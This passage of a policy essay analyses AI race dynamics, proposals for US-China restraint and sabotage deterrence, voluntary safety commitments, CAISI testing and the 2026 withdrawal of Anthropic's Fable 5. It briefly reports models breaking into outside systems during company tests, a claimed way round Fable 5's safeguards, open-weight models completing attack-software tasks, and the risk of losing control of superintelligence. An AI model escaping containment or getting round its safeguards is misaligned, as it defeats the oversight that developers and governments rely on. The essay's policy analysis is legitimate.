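Restraint is more feasible if the countries play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each can hold back until the other races, and then race in every later round. A country that breaks this truce gets 5 once and 1 in each round afterwards, instead of 4 every round. In this example, keeping the truce is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least 25%. However, a decisive victory would end the game, so the people who most fear losing have the least reason to expect such a truce to hold.

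### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this would make a race to build it self-defeating. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack the project's data centres before it finished, perhaps gambling that a limited attack would not lead to nuclear war. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals could steal the research and keep pace if their spies could get in, and would have more reason to attack if they could not.

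Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage over every other army would have to arrive very suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress. Sudden progress would leave researchers little time to learn how to control the system. Even if they did, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could destroy the democracy the project was meant to protect. A government that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning, as in the trust dilemma.

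They do not claim that danger alone is enough to stop a country. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. But an agreement with good inspections that cut the 20% chance to below 10% would reverse the decision.

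This is a strong argument against a crash programme, but most competition in AI takes other forms. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also take no position on how likely people are to lose control of it. An official who thinks the chance is tiny, and that China would not dare to attack, could still see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

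American commentators of different politics have started to treat restraint as a question of trust. In September, the free-market American Enterprise Institute published *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), which makes ensuring Chinese restraint a condition of slowing down. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published the same week by the centre-left Center for American Progress, urges the two governments to discuss a slower pace directly.

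### Why a close race is less safe

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition between AI teams affects safety. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

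A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can win by cutting its safety to just under *s* − D. It gains nothing by doing this as long as

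*s* − D ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*

which means that *s* is at most D / *e*. The leader therefore chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

Doubling the lead reduces the danger of the race exactly as much as halving the enmity does. This gives some support to people who want export controls to protect the American lead, provided the leader uses it for safety, and equal support to people who want a deal with China. It also explains how Anthropic can ask for both tighter controls on China and a slower pace for the whole industry without contradicting itself.

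Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about ability tends to make a race more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when they know nothing about ability, even their own, and 67% when they know everything. Teams that know they are close cut more corners. This suggests that publishing exactly how close a rival is could do harm if nothing restrains either side. It is not a reason for governments to avoid inspections, because teams in the model cannot make agreements.

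### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on how such attacks might escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

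In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of sabotage would not need to be very reliable. If a sabotaged country gets nothing, racing alone is worth less than 4 once sabotage succeeds more than 20% of the time. Deterrence would also not require a treaty or trust between the two governments.

A government can see a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it would have to stop a superintelligence project before it was finished, without knowing exactly how close it was. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need to draw their red lines much earlier, around activities they could observe. That would make deterrence more like a treaty on training. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition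 for AI Advantage* (2025).

Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Their predictions about how rivals would behave are similar to those of Hendrycks's group, but they treat the danger as a reason to negotiate.

### China's rules at home

If the race is a trust dilemma, the effect of restraint depends mainly on whether China would hold back too. Its government already requires pre-release checks that are stricter in form than anything in American federal law. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors check a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

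These tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and legal rights, and China's rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. Both are therefore weak evidence that China would limit dangerous abilities. A government framework from September 2025 does discuss loss of human control, but it is only guidance. Still, Chinese companies stayed within months of the American frontier while complying with licensing at home, so requiring approval before release does not necessarily prevent an industry from competing. They might have advanced faster without it, and the political tests could be less burdensome than serious tests for biological or cyber risks.

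### China's offers abroad

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the UN, China has called for a global framework, and it has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These positions make it harder to claim that China would reject every agreement.

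None of China's steps toward shared AI governance has required it to give up much. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader, and shared governance might also weaken the export controls that China opposes. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so an AI agreement could also collapse over an unrelated dispute. An offer to admit inspectors or to withhold a dangerous model would be better evidence of sincerity. But Beijing did act against illegal CFC-11 producers after foreign scientists exposed them, which suggests that it can enforce a global rule when outsiders can measure the result.

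### Open-weight releases

Chinese developers do not seem to be showing restraint in their open-weight releases. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing attack software, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If the United States slowed down and companies with these habits took the lead, the world would probably become more dangerous, which is the strongest point in favour of the American argument.

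Open weights do make verification easier in one respect. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without needing China's permission. Three months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, Chinese developers had not matched it on the browser test, so American restraint had gained at least that much time. Mythos Preview scored 57%, while GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's July assessment and Kimi K3 scored 32% later that month.

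### Whether customers switched after June

The United States could also lose customers through restraint. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to some of the most capable American models, and critics might expect foreign buyers to have turned to China.

Chinese models were popular by the autumn. China Daily reported figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), more than any other model on the service. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third with about 55 trillion, and two models from the phone maker Xiaomi were in the top ten.

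These figures include no comparison with the months before June and do not separate foreign customers from American ones, so they do not show that the June restrictions caused the shift. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around, and counting tokens gives cheap models more weight than counting revenue would. Chinese models had other attractions too. Kimi K3, released in July, cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a general comparison of text answers, according to Axios. A better test would compare the spending of customers who lost access in June with that of similar customers who kept it.

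Some foreign companies may well have decided to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup that no government could withdraw. But the June restrictions targeted foreign users, while an ordinary safety review would make American customers wait too. Even if foreign buyers were shown to have left because of the restrictions, that would be a better argument against sudden export bans than against testing models before release.

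## Whether voluntary partnership has worked

The US government's cooperation with AI companies on safety began before the Trump administration's policy. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. These commitments and the arrangements that followed provide more than three years of evidence on whether partnership works better than law.

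### The White House commitments

The companies made eight promises, including to have experts attack their models to find flaws, to share information about dangers with one another and the government, and to protect model weights from theft. The White House set up no system for checking whether they kept these promises.

Researchers later did much of that checking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

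| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that matched their commercial interests, such as reporting what a model can do, which also advertises the model. They did much worse on security, where 11 of the 16 had published no evidence that they protected their model weights.

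Companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence of it. They had mostly not promised to publish any, and a detailed account of their security could help a thief. Some signatories also do little model development. But the scoring was generous in other places. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that generated neither passed automatically.

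The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six may have cared more about safety or had more staff to write about it. They might have done the same without making any commitments to the White House.

### The Seoul commitments

Twenty companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This was a precautionary approach, but it was voluntary and each company regulated itself.

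Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) appeared. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

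Unsurprisingly, a new industry scored badly against standards that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades. It is fairer to compare AI companies with what the industry already does. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than their scores. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would decide to take them. Several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which would allow standards to slip across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the companies had written, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

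### Pledges to pause

The promise to stop was the most valuable part of the Seoul commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or cancelled similar pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalised open-weight models. The grades depend on the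 experts' judgement, but anyone can check the retreat on pausing by comparing the old pledges with the new ones.

A company is likely to break a unilateral pledge just when it matters, because its rivals can carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, pause at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. The condition is sensible, but no single company can meet it by making a promise.

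### Testing by CAISI

CAISI's testing agreements have produced more than the general pledges have. The Trump administration renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By 5 May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

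The testers get unusually good access. Developers often give them versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so they can see what it would do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons that they could not share with a company.

Some findings have led to quick repairs. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, faster than a regulator could have ordered the repair.

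That success is easy to explain because OpenAI had as much reason as the government to want a secure product. Cooperation would be harder if a finding required the company to delay a profitable model. NIST describes the results of its testing as "voluntary product improvements" and, in its announcement, mentions no power to postpone a release. CAISI has also published few of its results on American models, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers ignored a warning.

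OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had testing agreements with CAISI when they disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems. The agreements were meant for measuring what models can do, and did not put CAISI in charge of how a company contains a model during the company's own tests.

### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April 2026 persuaded the White House that it needed earlier access to models that were good at hacking. Officials drafted an executive order and invited technology executives to watch the president sign it, but the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders had phoned to object. Critics said publicly that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary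 review could become licensing.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, President Trump signed a revised order that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, on the basis of classified tests of hacking ability, which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

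The order defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* observes that the order does not define a trusted partner or say when anyone else may use the model. Tanner and colleagues add that it gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, and leaves unclear whether the new scheme will connect with CAISI's testing.

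The government may also lack the staff to use its access well. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies in charge of designing the scheme, lost a third of its workforce under Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model as capable as Mythos but with safeguards for general use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

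The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique and said it revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It also said that the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

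If Anthropic's account is right, the joint work had not produced an agreed safety standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The company refused, as it could under a voluntary system, and the government then used a law.

Export law was an odd basis for the order. The Commerce Department can tell a company privately that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet exports a model, because the user never receives the weights. In 2016 the department said that merely having potential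 access to a technology did not count as a release of it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

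### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which Altman called "bad news". The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, according to reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI consented to the delay, but it had just seen Anthropic's models become unavailable after Anthropic did not consent.

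Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

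The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. In September the government sent it 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. Marcus (2026) shared the first of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. By early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

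The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or to what a company can do if it disagrees with a finding.

### Danger, licensing or leverage

The administration's supporters can say it adapted sensibly to a real danger. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. On this view, officials learned of a weakness, removed Fable 5 and allowed it back 18 days later with better safeguards. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But if other public models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, removing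 Fable 5 achieved little.

Many critics instead see licensing without a law. They include the Center for American Progress on the left and Ball on the right. Ball wrote in a Foundation for American Innovation post that even the administration did not seem to know what it required. Transformer supports government oversight of dangerous models but called this version arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The executive order's disclaimer does not resolve their objection, because it limits only one section of the order and the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

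A third possibility is that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the June order, and the restrictions on OpenAI support that denial, since OpenAI had signed its own contract with the department. The measure against Anthropic was much harsher, but Anthropic had also refused to pause.

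By late June, two leading American developers could not fully release their newest models until officials agreed. This is best described as licensing, whatever the officials' motive. Determining whether they acted out of concern about danger or to gain leverage would require comparing the standards they applied to each company, which the government has not published.

Large companies may even prefer an informal system. Just Security argues that it suits firms with good access to the White House, because they can help decide which competitors and customers get new technology early. But it also creates uncertainty. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Ball thought the sudden withdrawal undermined the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad.

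### The software flaws that Project Glasswing found

Partnership succeeded more clearly in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, for as little as $50 a run. Defenders could start fixing the flaws before the public had a comparable model.

Repairs came much more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4%. The true share may be higher if the list is out of date, and some of the flaws were probably minor.

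A model can find many flaws at once, but someone must confirm each one, change the code and check that the change breaks nothing else. Customers then have to install the repair. Large companies can speed up repairs. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year. Many free programs each depend on a few volunteers, who cannot speed up repairs in the same way.

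The head start was therefore real but mostly unused. Chinese developers had not matched Mythos at attacking browsers three months after Anthropic withheld it, but most of the listed flaws remained open long after that. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), so the danger is smaller than the backlog suggests. Even so, governments would probably gain more from paying for repairs than from finding more flaws.

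Glasswing also supports staged release rather than rapid deployment. It worked because Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while defenders used it. If the company had released it to everyone in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. The slow repairs suggest that a 30-day stage is often too short.

### Productivity and the cost of waiting

Advocates of rapid deployment expect large economic gains, so delay should cause measurable economic losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War. AI may have raised the figure, but productivity also depends on investment, the mix of jobs and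 the business cycle, so the figure alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

The wider economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because companies invested heavily in AI. Spending on building data centres would count towards growth even if the models had not yet made any customer more productive. Both figures are compatible with much larger gains later, since businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

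To estimate roughly what a review might cost, suppose AI supplied half a percentage point of annual productivity growth, about a quarter of the total. In a $30 trillion economy, that adds about $150 billion to output each year. If a rule delayed all of these gains by a month, output would be lower by a twelfth of that amount, or $12.5 billion a year, for as long as the delay lasted.

The actual cost would probably be much lower. Customers can keep using existing models during a review, and a hospital or bank that needs a year to adopt a new model loses little by getting it a month later. A surprise withdrawal is more disruptive, because customers have already built the model into their work. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when the order arrived. A compulsory review before the launch might have disrupted them less than the voluntary system did.

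### The companies' offer at the G7

Five days after the Commerce Department's letter, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, in Évian, France, and asked for an American-led coalition to set common rules and standards. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei wanted the countries to exclude China and cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

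Common standards would spare the companies a different set of rules in each country. They could also help governments, most of which cannot test frontier models well on their own. But if the companies wrote the standards, they would be deciding how they are supervised. Leaving out China would also exclude the developers closest behind these companies.

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged governments to accept the offer, but wanted the standards to be enforceable and written with the help of governments and civil society. He would also extend them beyond technical matters to the companies' conduct, including whether they give competitors fair access to computing power.

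Wheeler takes two models from finance. One is FATF, the anti-money-laundering body whose blacklist banks heed. The other is the Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. National regulators then turn those standards into binding rules. Similarly, AI companies could help write a common test, and each country's regulator could make it compulsory.

The Basel approach would not need a new world authority, but it depends on governments being willing to regulate at home. The United States has no federal law that would let a regulator enforce such a test. The G7 leaders did not fill this gap at Évian. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but that their formal declarations did not mention the group's existing voluntary scheme for AI companies to report on their safety practices.

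### What partnership could not compel

Voluntary cooperation gave officials and defenders early access to frontier models while Congress passed no law. A compulsory system would have taken longer to set up, and companies might have shared less with an agency that could punish them.

Voluntary partnership worked least well when companies did not want to do what was asked of them, such as keeping a pledge to pause. Meta was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements. When Anthropic refused to delay Fable 5, the government had no voluntary means left to secure a delay.

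The arrangement did not bind the government either. Under a final clause, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer that gives officials 30 days of access therefore has no guarantee that they will finish on time, treat its competitors the same way or let it release the model afterwards.

Some partners now want a law. An OpenAI executive said in June that the company would press for mandatory evaluations, arguing that no developer should make such decisions alone. When Anthropic protested against the withdrawal of Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".
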